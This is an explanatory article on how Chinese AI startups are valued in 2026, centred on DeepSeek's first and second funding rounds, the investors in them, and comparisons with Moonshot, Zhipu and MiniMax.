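# DeepSeek's $50 billion valuation and the ranking of Chinese AI startups in 2026

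## How AI companies are valued, and the companies compared here

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal and The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first funding round, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. The Journal said this made DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup.

DeepSeek's $50 billion valuation is a price for the whole company, worked out from what investors pay for part of it. By the time of that valuation, two of its Chinese rivals had shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where buyers and sellers set a new price every trading day. A ranking that includes all of them therefore mixes valuations based on private investment with prices set by daily trading.

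### Funding rounds

A company can raise money by selling new shares to investors, which is called a funding round. For example, if a company has 90 shares and investors pay 10 million yuan for 10 new ones, they own a tenth of the company, and the whole company is valued at 100 million yuan. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. Subtracting the money raised gives the pre-money valuation, which here is 90 million yuan.

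Press reports often don't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, and in large rounds the difference is large. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan more at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, which makes at least 490 billion post-money. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) gave the plan as up to 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion, without specifying which kind. If DeepSeek raised the full 50 billion, its pre-money valuation would be 450 billion if the 500 billion includes the new money, and its post-money valuation would be 550 billion if it doesn't.

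The arithmetic also assumes that all shares are alike and that the company is selling new ones. When an early employee or investor sells existing shares instead, the money goes to the seller, and the company's value is the same before and after the sale. Shares can also carry different rights. Most of DeepSeek's June investors paid into a limited partnership, a fund in which one partner makes the decisions and the others only contribute money. DeepSeek's founder is the partner who makes the decisions, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026). The usual calculation gives the investors' stakes the same price per share as the founder's, even though theirs carry no vote.

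### Prices on the stock market

An unlisted company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Companies usually list through an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the general public. Once a company is listed, nobody has to negotiate a price for the whole company, because its market capitalisation is its share price times its number of shares.

Suppose the invented company lists its 100 shares on a stock exchange. The founders and early investors keep 92, and the other 8 are traded occasionally. Each share cost 1 million yuan in the funding round. If a buyer now pays 1.5 million for a single share, that one purchase raises the market capitalisation from 100 million to 150 million. The 92 shares are also counted at the new price, although their owners have not tried to sell them and would almost certainly push the price down if they tried to sell them all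 at once.

Those 8 shares are the free float, the part of a listed company's shares that can currently be traded. A small free float makes the price volatile, because even a few eager buyers must compete for very few shares. The other shares are often under a lock-up, a period during which an investor has agreed not to sell. When a lock-up ends, the free float grows, and the price may well drop as early holders sell. Unlisted companies can ask for lock-ups too, and DeepSeek's commercial investors accepted one of five years (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*). A listed company that wants more money can arrange a share placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors.

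A private valuation can be as reliable as a stock-market one, because investors in a funding round usually see accounts that the public does not and commit large sums at the agreed price. But it becomes outdated between rounds. DeepSeek's June valuation was still its latest completed one in September, while the market had repriced its listed rivals every trading day in between.

The choice of exchange also matters because it determines which investors set the price. Mainland exchanges give a company access to domestic investors, including small private ones, but only limited access to foreign funds. Hong Kong's investors are much more international. Gordon sees a pattern in recent listings in which companies regarded as "national champions" go to the mainland first, while large internet companies still prefer Hong Kong. Technology companies that list on the mainland often choose the STAR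 Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's technology board.

### Revenue and revenue multiples

A revenue multiple, which is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue, makes it easier to compare companies of very different sizes. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a valuation of over $30 billion and yearly revenue of $300 million for Moonshot AI, another of DeepSeek's rivals, which is a multiple of about 100.

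That $300 million is Moonshot's annualised revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12 or the latest quarter's multiplied by four, rather than its revenue over an actual year. Companies also call this run-rate revenue or, for subscriptions, annual recurring revenue (ARR). A company that sells 10 million yuan of products in June has an annualised revenue of 120 million yuan, even if it sold almost nothing in January. For a fast-growing business, this is a fairer guide to its present size than last year's accounts, but it assumes that sales will stay at their latest level for a full year.

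The two measures can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeek. In mid-July The Information reported that the company's annualised revenue was at least $400 million. Six weeks later the same outlet reported that its revenue from January to July totalled about 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million. Annualised revenue of $400 million is about $33 million a month, nearly half of that seven-month total. Either sales had jumped just before the July report, or the two figures measure different things.

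The multiple depends heavily on how annual revenue is estimated. At $50 billion, DeepSeek was worth about 125 times an annualised revenue of $400 million. Extending the seven months' actual revenue to a full year at the same average pace gives a multiple above 400.

### The four companies

**DeepSeek.** Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 and funded it without outside money for almost three years. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 while needing far less hardware, and released a successor, V4-Pro, in April 2026. Both are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run them. DeepSeek is unlisted, but in September TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relayed a Reuters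 report that it had hired CITIC, a Chinese investment bank, to prepare a listing. Gordon gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date for the listing.

**Moonshot AI.** Yang Zhilin and two friends from Tsinghua University, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023. Its chatbot and models are called Kimi. The open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot is also unlisted. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that it has applied confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A confidential application lets the authorities examine the draft prospectus before it is made public. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) put the listing in the first quarter of 2027.

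**Zhipu** is the oldest of the four companies. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi started it in Beijing in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University, and its main product is the GLM family of open-weight models. It has used the brand Z.ai abroad since 2025. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The Hong Kong companies registry certified a new English name, Z.AI Co., Ltd., on 8 July, as the company announced in *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). The stock exchange began using the new name on 17 July, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026), so share-price tables from June still carry the name Knowledge Atlas. The stock code remained 2513. In the filing that first proposed the new name, the company also proposed a second share issue, in Shanghai, which needed approval from its shareholders, the Shanghai exchange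 and China's securities regulator.

**MiniMax.** Yan Junjie and several other researchers from SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, founded MiniMax in Shanghai in December 2021. It develops language models, most recently M4, and runs consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo and Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu's.

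### How private prices become known, and exchange rates

The share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax are public. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not routinely required to publish their finances, and DeepSeek has never announced its June round. Most valuations of private companies therefore reach the public through journalists who quote unnamed sources. The Information attributed its June report on DeepSeek to "two people with direct knowledge of the matter". When the news agency AFP followed up, DeepSeek did not respond, and the investors AFP asked either declined to comment or did not reply, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek valued at more than 50 bn after funding round reports*.

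Such sources may know the terms well, but they may also have an interest in the figure, since a high reported valuation can help a company that is still looking for investors. Even if many articles agree on a number, that may add little confirmation, because they can rely on the same reports. SiliconANGLE and AFP both relied on the Journal and The Information, and Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* relied on the Journal. Some articles also drop caveats. SiliconANGLE wrote that the round "reportedly" made DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup, whereas Semafor stated the ranking as fact.

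Prices leaked during talks deserve the most caution and are best read as asking prices. Fortune (2026) recounted in May that reports in mid-April had DeepSeek raising money at a valuation of $10 billion. Within three weeks the figure was $20 billion, by 6 May it was higher again, and in June the round closed at more than $50 billion. In late July Fortune described negotiations for DeepSeek's next round as fluid and left open whether the company would go ahead, but by October it had raised $15 billion, nearly double its initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

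Better evidence sometimes comes from an investor in an unlisted company that is itself listed and has to tell its shareholders what it bought. Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, disclosed in July that a fund in which it had invested had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265% in DeepSeek. That implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan for the whole company. AsiaOne cautioned that this is not quite the official price of the round, because Korrun did not specify whether the fund had bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them. But the figure is based on a named company's stock-exchange filing, and it fits what the unnamed sources had told reporters in June.

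AsiaOne's headline gave those 350.88 billion yuan as "$67b" in Singapore dollars, or about US$52 billion. The headline figure looks much higher than the price in the June reports because it is in a different currency.

A US dollar bought about 6.75 yuan in the summer of 2026, based on the conversions in The Information's reports. It buys about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars, a rate that barely changes because Hong Kong's monetary authority keeps its currency within a narrow band against the US dollar. The conversions below use these rates, so 100 billion yuan is about $14.8 billion and 100 billion Hong Kong dollars is about $12.8 billion. "Dollar" on its own means the US dollar.

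## DeepSeek's first funding round, June 2026

### From $10 billion to more than $50 billion

DeepSeek had long relied on money from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and had turned down offers from leading Chinese venture capital firms and technology groups. On 17 April, The Information reported that the company was in talks to raise outside money. DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), so it was offering investors about 3% of the company.

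Five days later, the proposed valuation had doubled to more than $20 billion because the first talks had drawn so much interest, according to a source cited in The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus Valuation*. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, were both in talks to invest. Tencent later did, but Alibaba does not appear in the investor lists the press published in June.

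By 6 May, the valuation had more than doubled again, to about $45 billion, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China's 'Big Fund' leads investment talks*. The Big Fund is the Chinese state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. The same day, Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) reported a valuation of up to $50 billion and a target of $3 billion to $4 billion in new money. By 8 May, the fundraising target had risen to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly seeks over $7 billion in funding, setting Chinese AI record* (2026), citing The Information.

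DeepSeek's products probably don't explain why its valuation rose fivefold in under three weeks. The company released its V4 model in April, but Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round* (2026) noted that outside evaluations placed it behind the best models of some US and Chinese competitors. A likelier explanation is the stock market's valuation of Zhipu. The Financial Times put Zhipu's market capitalisation at $52 billion in early May, so investors had reason to think $10 billion was cheap for DeepSeek, a much more famous laboratory.

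DeepSeek's valuation changed little after early May. On 22 May, *Chinese EV Battery Giant CATL Plans to Invest in DeepSeek*, by Osawa and Liu, put it at more than 350 billion yuan ($51.4 billion), and the round closed in mid-June at about that level. The Information first reported the news on the evening of 15 June in California (16 June in China), putting the amount raised at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and the valuation at more than $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported similar figures from its own sources on 16 June.

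The Journal also ranked DeepSeek as China's most valuable AI startup, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Fakti. The Information called the round the biggest first-time fundraising by a Chinese startup. Within two days, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* in the South China Morning Post, more cautiously described DeepSeek as "one of" China's most valuable AI startups, ahead of Moonshot at $30 billion but behind Zhipu, whose market capitalisation was $95 billion. Because Zhipu is publicly listed, the Journal's ranking is correct only if it is limited to unlisted startups.

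### Why DeepSeek took outside money

The first motive was to keep staff. Stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, typically make up most of an AI researcher's pay. Rival startups had used options and high valuations to lure away DeepSeek's researchers (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek could offer options too, but nobody knew what they were worth, because no outsider had ever bought a share. The Financial Times reported that Liang therefore planned to raise a nominal sum just to establish a price. Zhang (2026) gave the same reason in April in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation*.

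Even a small sale solves that problem. If investors buy 3% of the company at a $10 billion valuation, a researcher with options on 0.01% of it knows that the underlying shares are worth $1 million. At the June price, they were worth about $5.2 million. This gave Liang a reason to want a high price, whatever he planned to do with the money.

DeepSeek raised some 25 times its original target, an increase that keeping staff doesn't explain. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, had changed his mind. Anthropic released a preview in April and described the model as powerful enough to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Liang concluded that matching models of this class would take far more data and computing power, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge*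 (2026), which drew on The Information's account.

The timing fits, since the preview and the first talks were both in April. But $300 million is an oddly small request from a founder who had just decided he needed far more computing power. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Liang decided to raise more as the valuation rose. One prospective investor told the Financial Times in May that he might raise more for computing because the valuation had risen so far. This is plausible because raising $7.4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion would have meant selling about 43% of the company, compared with about 14% at the June valuation.

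Export bans prevent DeepSeek from spending the money on the best American chips, so it has no reason to match the computing budgets of its US rivals, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Reuters. It can still build with Chinese hardware. *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (Sun, 2026) reports that by mid-June the company was recruiting for its own data centre in Inner Mongolia.

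### What Liang told the investors

In May, Liang met investors online and made very few commercial promises. A source told Jiang that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of AI models and had no interest in anything else. Liang's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May that he had put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation.

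More detail came out in July, when a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting began to circulate as a PDF on the Chinese internet. The newsletter The Low Down published parts of it and linked it to the first round. According to Fortune, DeepSeek did not respond to reporters' questions about the document. Its wording is therefore uncertain, but its main message matches what Jiang's source had described a month earlier.

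In the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek was not trying to compete for consumer traffic or enterprise revenue, or to become the next ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to TechNode (2026). The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, reported that he also expected to keep the most advanced models open and argued that a company can give its models away and still make money. Fortune reported that Chinese media had quoted him acknowledging DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States.

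Other reports seem to conflict with this. In early May, The Information's sources had said that DeepSeek would speed up its commercial efforts, and its revenue did grow quickly over the summer. Liang may have been lowering expectations, or he may regard sales as a way to pay for research. Either way, the investors who bought at a valuation of more than $50 billion had heard him say that revenue was not his priority, so they were betting on the research or on him changing his mind later.

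### The terms

Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, two fifths of the total. All but one of the outside investors paid into a limited partnership that he controls, so he casts the votes that come with their stake. Their five-year lock-up runs until mid-2031.

In return, they received some rights that ordinary small shareholders lack. Sun listed preferential access to financial information and priority in later funding rounds. A person familiar with the matter told Sun that Liang's team also made every participating fund reveal its backers, so that stakes could not end up with unknown parties.

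The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund. It invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up.

TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) gave the amounts invested by the seven largest known investors other than two financial firms, Monolith Management and Shixiang Capital. Those two firms' investments became known through stock-exchange filings in July. The stakes in the first seven rows below are estimates that assume every investor bought in at the same post-money valuation, 350.9 billion yuan. The stakes in the last two rows come from the filings.

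| Investor | Billion yuan | Stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder | 20 | 5.70% (new shares only) |
| Tencent, internet company | 10 | 2.85% |
| CATL, battery maker | 5 | 1.42% |
| JD.com, online retailer | 3 | 0.85% |
| NetEase, games developer | 3 | 0.85% |
| IDG Capital, investment firm | 3 | 0.85% |
| State AI fund | 1 | 0.28% |
| Fund run by Monolith Management | 2.9 | 0.83% |
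| Jiuan Medical, through a Shixiang Capital vehicle | 0.75 | about 0.21% |

These sums total 48.65 billion yuan, nearly all of the round. Reuters' sources expected fewer than ten investors in early June, which is consistent with the nine named here.

The state played a much smaller part in the round than the press had expected. In early May the Financial Times described the Big Fund as leading the round, and Reuters named the national AI fund, whose main backer is the Big Fund, as a possible lead investor. The AI fund ultimately supplied about 2% of the money, and Liang took the leading role himself.

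Liang gave up almost no control in the round. He controlled 89.5% of DeepSeek beforehand, the Financial Times reported, citing company filings. If DeepSeek issued only new shares, each with one vote, the 50 billion yuan bought 14.2% of the enlarged company and reduced his existing holding to about 76.7%. His own 20 billion yuan added 5.7%. The partnership's outside investors put in about 29 billion yuan for another 8.3%, and he controls those votes too. In total, he would control about 90.7% of the votes, slightly more than before the round.

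Liang would have easily outvoted everyone else even if all the investors had received votes. The partnership matters more for later rounds, because it lets DeepSeek sell much more equity before his control is at risk.

### Pre-money and post-money figures

The press reported several valuations for this round. Some differ because the price was rising, and others because only some reports included the new money.

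| Date (2026) | Source | Valuation | Kind | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Bloomberg Law | at least $10 billion | not specified | at least $300 million |
| 22 April | The Information | more than $20 billion | not specified | not given |
| 6 May | Financial Times | about $45 billion | not specified | not given |
| 6 May | Reuters | up to $50 billion | not specified | $3–4 billion |
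| 22 May | TMTPost | $45 billion | pre-money | 70 billion yuan |
| 22 May | Osawa and Liu | more than 350 billion yuan ($51.4 billion) | post-money | about 50 billion yuan |
| 3 June | Reuters | 350–400 billion yuan ($52–59 billion) | post-money | about 50 billion yuan |
| 15 June | The Information | more than $50 billion | not specified | more than 50 billion yuan |
| 18 June | Jiang | about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) | post-money | about 50 billion yuan |

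The $45 billion and $52 billion figures probably reflect the same price. If DeepSeek was worth $45 billion before the investment and took in $7.4 billion, it was worth $52.4 billion afterwards, or a little over 350 billion yuan. The apparent $7 billion rise between the headlines of early May and mid-June would then be entirely the money invested.

The 70 billion yuan in TMTPost's report is harder to explain, because DeepSeek raised only a little over 50 billion. In *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, crossingriver suggested that the terms were still changing or that reporters treated the founder's contribution differently. The second explanation would fit the figures, since 50 billion yuan plus Liang's 20 billion makes 70 billion, but in the final list his 20 billion is part of the 50 billion.

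Jiang's figure of 400 billion yuan, which came from a single source, is the outlier. It may count the 50 billion yuan of new money twice, by adding it to a 350 billion yuan valuation that already included it. It may also reflect a higher price paid by some investors. The best check on the figure is a document that Anhui Korrun published a month later.

### The Anhui Korrun filing

Korrun's filing of 16 July concerned a fund run by Monolith Management, into which a subsidiary of the luggage maker had put 40 million yuan, as AsiaOne reported. Dividing the fund's 2.9 billion yuan by its indirect stake of 0.8265% gives the value of the whole company:

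2.9 billion yuan ÷ 0.008265 = 350.9 billion yuan, or about $52 billion.

Korrun disclosed an indirect stake of 0.0114% in DeepSeek. Its 40 million yuan is 1.38% of the fund, which holds 0.8265% of DeepSeek.

Jiuan Medical, another Chinese company, disclosed that it had invested 750 million yuan through the Shixiang Capital vehicle for about 0.21% of DeepSeek. Dividing the investment by the stake gives a valuation of about 357 billion yuan. Because Jiuan rounded its percentage, the valuation could be anywhere from 349 billion to 366 billion yuan, a range that includes Korrun's figure. Jiuan and Korrun therefore seem to have paid the same or nearly the same price, although they invested through different fund managers.

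Neither disclosure is consistent with a valuation of 400 billion yuan. At that valuation, 2.9 billion yuan would have bought 0.725% of DeepSeek, and Jiuan's money would have bought 0.19%. If Jiang's source was right, Monolith's and Shixiang's investors got a noticeably better deal than another investor in the round.

Korrun's figure also dates from June, although it became public a month later. The fund's investors had paid by 17 June, the day after the press reported that the round had closed. Korrun learned on 15 July that the investment was complete.

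Korrun left out the details needed to tell whether 350.9 billion yuan is a pre-money or a post-money valuation. It is post-money if the fund bought new shares and its percentage is a share of the company after the round. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats it as post-money. This is very likely correct, since eight weeks earlier Osawa and Liu had given almost the same number and specified that it included the new capital.

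The valuation calculated from the filing is still approximate. It counts all of the fund's 2.9 billion yuan as the price of the stake, but fund managers often keep some money for fees and expenses. If Monolith kept 2%, the implied valuation falls to about 344 billion yuan. Korrun also had no reason to disclose what Tencent, the state fund or Liang paid per share, so the claim that everyone paid the same price still depends on unnamed sources. The filing does show that outside investors bought into DeepSeek at a valuation of about $52 billion.

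### Whether $52 billion was a market price

A market price normally comes from buyers and sellers with opposing interests, but Liang was both the controlling owner of the company selling the shares and the largest buyer.

If the sole owner of a company pays it 10 billion yuan for new shares equal to 1% of it, the usual arithmetic values the company at 1 trillion yuan. But he has only moved his own money into a company he owns entirely, and he could have chosen any price. Liang was close to this position. He owned about 82% of DeepSeek after the round, so he still owned about 82 fen of every yuan he paid in.

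He also gained from a high valuation. At half the pre-money valuation, the outsiders' 30 billion yuan would have bought 15% of DeepSeek instead of 8.5%. His 20 billion yuan shows he was willing to put a large amount of cash into the company, but it is almost no evidence of what the company would sell for.

Outside investors supplied the remaining 30 billion yuan, or about $4.4 billion. Half of it came from CATL and Tencent, which both had business reasons to invest. Osawa and Liu noted that CATL is trying to sell power equipment to AI data centres. Tencent added DeepSeek's model to its Yuanbao app in February 2025, and its own model, Hunyuan, trails those of its domestic rivals. Reuters suggested that closer ties with DeepSeek could help Tencent keep up with Alibaba. Such investors may pay more than the shares alone would justify. The investors who mainly want a financial return, IDG, Monolith's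 fund and Jiuan, together supplied about 6.7 billion yuan (close to $1 billion), less than a quarter of the outside money.

The valuation applies one price to all shares, which is not strictly valid because Liang's shares carry control and the partnership's investors have none. This probably makes the valuation too low, since investors who paid this much for restricted shares would presumably have paid at least as much for the same shares with votes and the freedom to sell.

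The five-year lock-up is a more serious restriction than the limit on voting, because five years is a very long time in AI and a vote has little value when one man holds over 80% of the shares. If DeepSeek lists in 2027, the partnership's investors may be unable to sell for years while the share price falls. Their right to join later rounds partly compensates for this, and it soon became useful because DeepSeek was asking new investors for a much higher price by late July.

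Investors accepted these terms, and apparently some who wanted to invest could not. In April, people at state-owned investment institutions told Zhang that places in the round were extremely scarce and mostly out of reach for ordinary institutions. Sun described many investors eager to get in, and The Low Down called the round fully subscribed. People close to a deal have reasons to talk it up, so the terms are stronger evidence of demand. Investors who wanted a Chinese AI company could have bought shares in Zhipu or MiniMax in Hong Kong, with votes and the freedom to sell. DeepSeek's founder was still able to make investors silent partners for five years and check the identities of their backers, so he probably could have charged more.

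The buyers were a narrow group, however. The United States has banned its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026), and the ban probably held the price down. Investors who thought $52 billion too much for DeepSeek could not push the price down by selling, as shareholders can on a stock exchange. They could only stay away, which had no effect on the price because more investors wanted to buy than the round had room for.

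The state AI fund bought shares with votes and no lock-up in the same round. If it paid more per share than the partnership, the difference would in principle be the price of avoiding the restrictions, although a state investor might also have obtained those rights for political reasons. At the partnership's price, the fund's 1 billion yuan would have bought 0.28% of DeepSeek, but the size of its actual stake is not public.

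## DeepSeek's second funding round, July to November 2026

### Talks, a pause and a doubled target

DeepSeek was negotiating with investors again within a month of closing its first round. On 15 July, *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) reported talks at a pre-money valuation of about $70 billion. One of Jiang's sources said the talks came so soon because the first round had admitted only a few backers and others still wanted to invest. Bloomberg reported a similar pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion). Reports differed more on how much DeepSeek would raise. Bloomberg's sources said at least 10 billion yuan, while The Information reported a target of 50 billion yuan.

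The talks stopped after the purported transcript of Liang's meeting with investors spread online. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek verbally told some prospective investors they would no longer be signing agreements in the coming days. Their sources attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration with the online reports of his remarks.

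By 5 August the talks had resumed, with a target of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan and a possible agreement later that month, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). No deal was reached in August. On 4 September the business magazine Caijing was still reporting the same price and target, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026), which described investors competing for places in the round. Some of them argued that current cash flow is a poor basis for pricing an AI developer, and that the price depends on the quality of its future models and its chances of reaching AGI.

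In late September, The Information reported that DeepSeek was in the final stage of raising $7.5 billion. According to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), The Information reported on 22 October that DeepSeek had closed the round with about $15 billion, twice the September figure. Eight days later, it reported that the round had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion).

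Demand led DeepSeek to raise its target twice, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* in 钛媒体, the Chinese edition of TMTPost. The Information's sources said DeepSeek was responding to the rising price of Nvidia chips and wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million yuan to about 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, also in 钛媒体.

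Higher chip prices can explain only about 13 billion of the extra 55 billion yuan. About 3,300 servers would cost 50 billion yuan at 15 million each and 63 billion at 19 million. The rest of the increase must reflect reserves, bigger plans or simply the fact that the money was on offer.

DeepSeek did not raise its valuation in response to the extra demand. The pre-money valuation in the August reports was about 500 billion yuan, and company records from November suggest that investors bought in at that valuation.

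### What the company registry shows

On 17 November, DeepSeek registered the new shares with the authorities. Its registered capital rose from 16.4475 million yuan to 19.9187 million. Registered capital is a nominal sum divided among a Chinese company's shareholders. It is usually tiny compared with what investors pay, but each shareholder's share of it normally equals their share of the company. A new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, holds 17.265% of DeepSeek on behalf of 31 investors.

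The registry does not record how much the investors paid. Dividing the reported 105.5 billion yuan by the partnership's stake gives a first estimate of the post-money valuation:

105.5 billion yuan ÷ 0.17265 = 611 billion yuan.

This is within 1% of the reported 615.5 billion, but it assumes that all the money went through the partnership. Tencent's investment gives a check that doesn't need the total. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan and holds 9.57% of the partnership, so its indirect stake from this round is 9.57% of 17.265%, or 1.652% of DeepSeek:

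10 billion yuan ÷ 0.01652 = 605 billion yuan.

The gap between 611 billion and 605 billion is probably due to the national AI fund buying shares directly instead of through the partnership. The fund bought its first-round shares directly and reportedly invested 1 billion yuan again in the second round. If 10 billion yuan bought 9.57% of the partnership, the whole partnership paid in about 104.5 billion, which is 1 billion less than the reported total. The registry is also consistent with a direct purchase, because the new shares make up 17.43% of DeepSeek and the partnership holds only 17.27%. The remaining 0.16% is worth about 1 billion yuan.

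The increase in registered capital also gives the pre-money valuation. DeepSeek's capital grew by 21.1%, so the new money should equal 21.1% of what the company was worth before:

105.5 billion yuan ÷ 0.211 = 500 billion yuan.

This matches the price reported since early August, and makes the post-money valuation 605.5 billion yuan, or about $90 billion.

The press figure of 615.5 billion yuan is therefore 10 billion higher than the valuation calculated from the registry. The difference could come from a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, or from shares not yet in the registry, such as those promised to staff or sold to an investor who hadn't yet paid. It is under 2%, and both figures are roughly $90 billion.

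These checks still depend on two leaked sums, the 105.5 billion yuan total and Tencent's 10 billion. Other investors' registered contributions lend those sums some support. The records list Tencent's contribution as 328.949 million yuan, so a payment of 10 billion would be 30.4 times the registered amount. Applying the same factor to the entries for the manufacturers Midea, vivo and Luxshare gives 3 billion, 3 billion and 2.9 billion yuan. These are the sort of round sums investors agree on, and they fall within the range of 1 billion to 3 billion that The Information reported for such companies.

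Shares bought in the June round had gained about 42% on paper by the second round, assuming DeepSeek issued no other shares between the rounds. Its headline valuation rose 73%, from 350.9 billion yuan to 605.5 billion, but the second figure includes 105.5 billion of new cash. Without that cash, the existing shares were valued at 500 billion.

### Who invested

Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors. Tencent matched the 10 billion yuan it had invested in June, while CATL and its chairman doubled their contribution to 10 billion. Monolith Management more than doubled its investment, to 7.5 billion, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's breakdown. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the telecoms operator China Mobile and a CITIC Securities entity each supplied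 about 7.7% of the partnership's money. Each share works out at about 8 billion yuan.

The table lists the investors whose contributions are known or can be calculated. The stakes are calculated assuming that everyone in a round paid the same price, and are adjusted for the second round's dilution of first-round shares.

| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan | Stake after both rounds |
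|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4.0% |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Monolith Management | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| China Mobile | – | about 8 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities entity | – | about 8 | 1.3% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| Boyu Capital, investment firm | – | 3.5 | 0.6% |
| Midea, appliance maker | – | 3 | 0.5% |
| vivo, phone maker | – | 3 | 0.5% |
| Luxshare, electronics manufacturer | – | 2.9 | 0.5% |
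| State AI fund | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |

Other new investors included the delivery company Meituan, the carmaker Geely, the travel agency Ctrip and the social network Xiaohongshu. The memory chip maker CXMT also took part, as did SMIC, a state-owned company that manufactures processors designed by other firms. The amounts they invested are not public.

State investors supplied about 27% of the money, or some 28.5 billion yuan, compared with 2% in June. The state AI fund contributed only 1 billion of this. Most of the rest came from China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, CITIC Securities and the insurer China Life, which put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. These are large businesses with commercial reasons to own part of DeepSeek, so the 27% does not measure government subsidy. But the increase since June gives institutions close to the state a much larger financial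 interest in DeepSeek's success.

The second price is also better evidence of DeepSeek's value than the first, because outsiders paid for almost the whole round. In June, Liang supplied two fifths of the money while controlling the company selling the shares. In the second round, the partnership and the AI fund, which apparently bought directly, took all the new shares, and Liang's share of the partnership is negligible. Venture capital firms, which mainly want a financial return, contributed 26.5%, or about 28 billion yuan, roughly four times what financial investors contributed in June.

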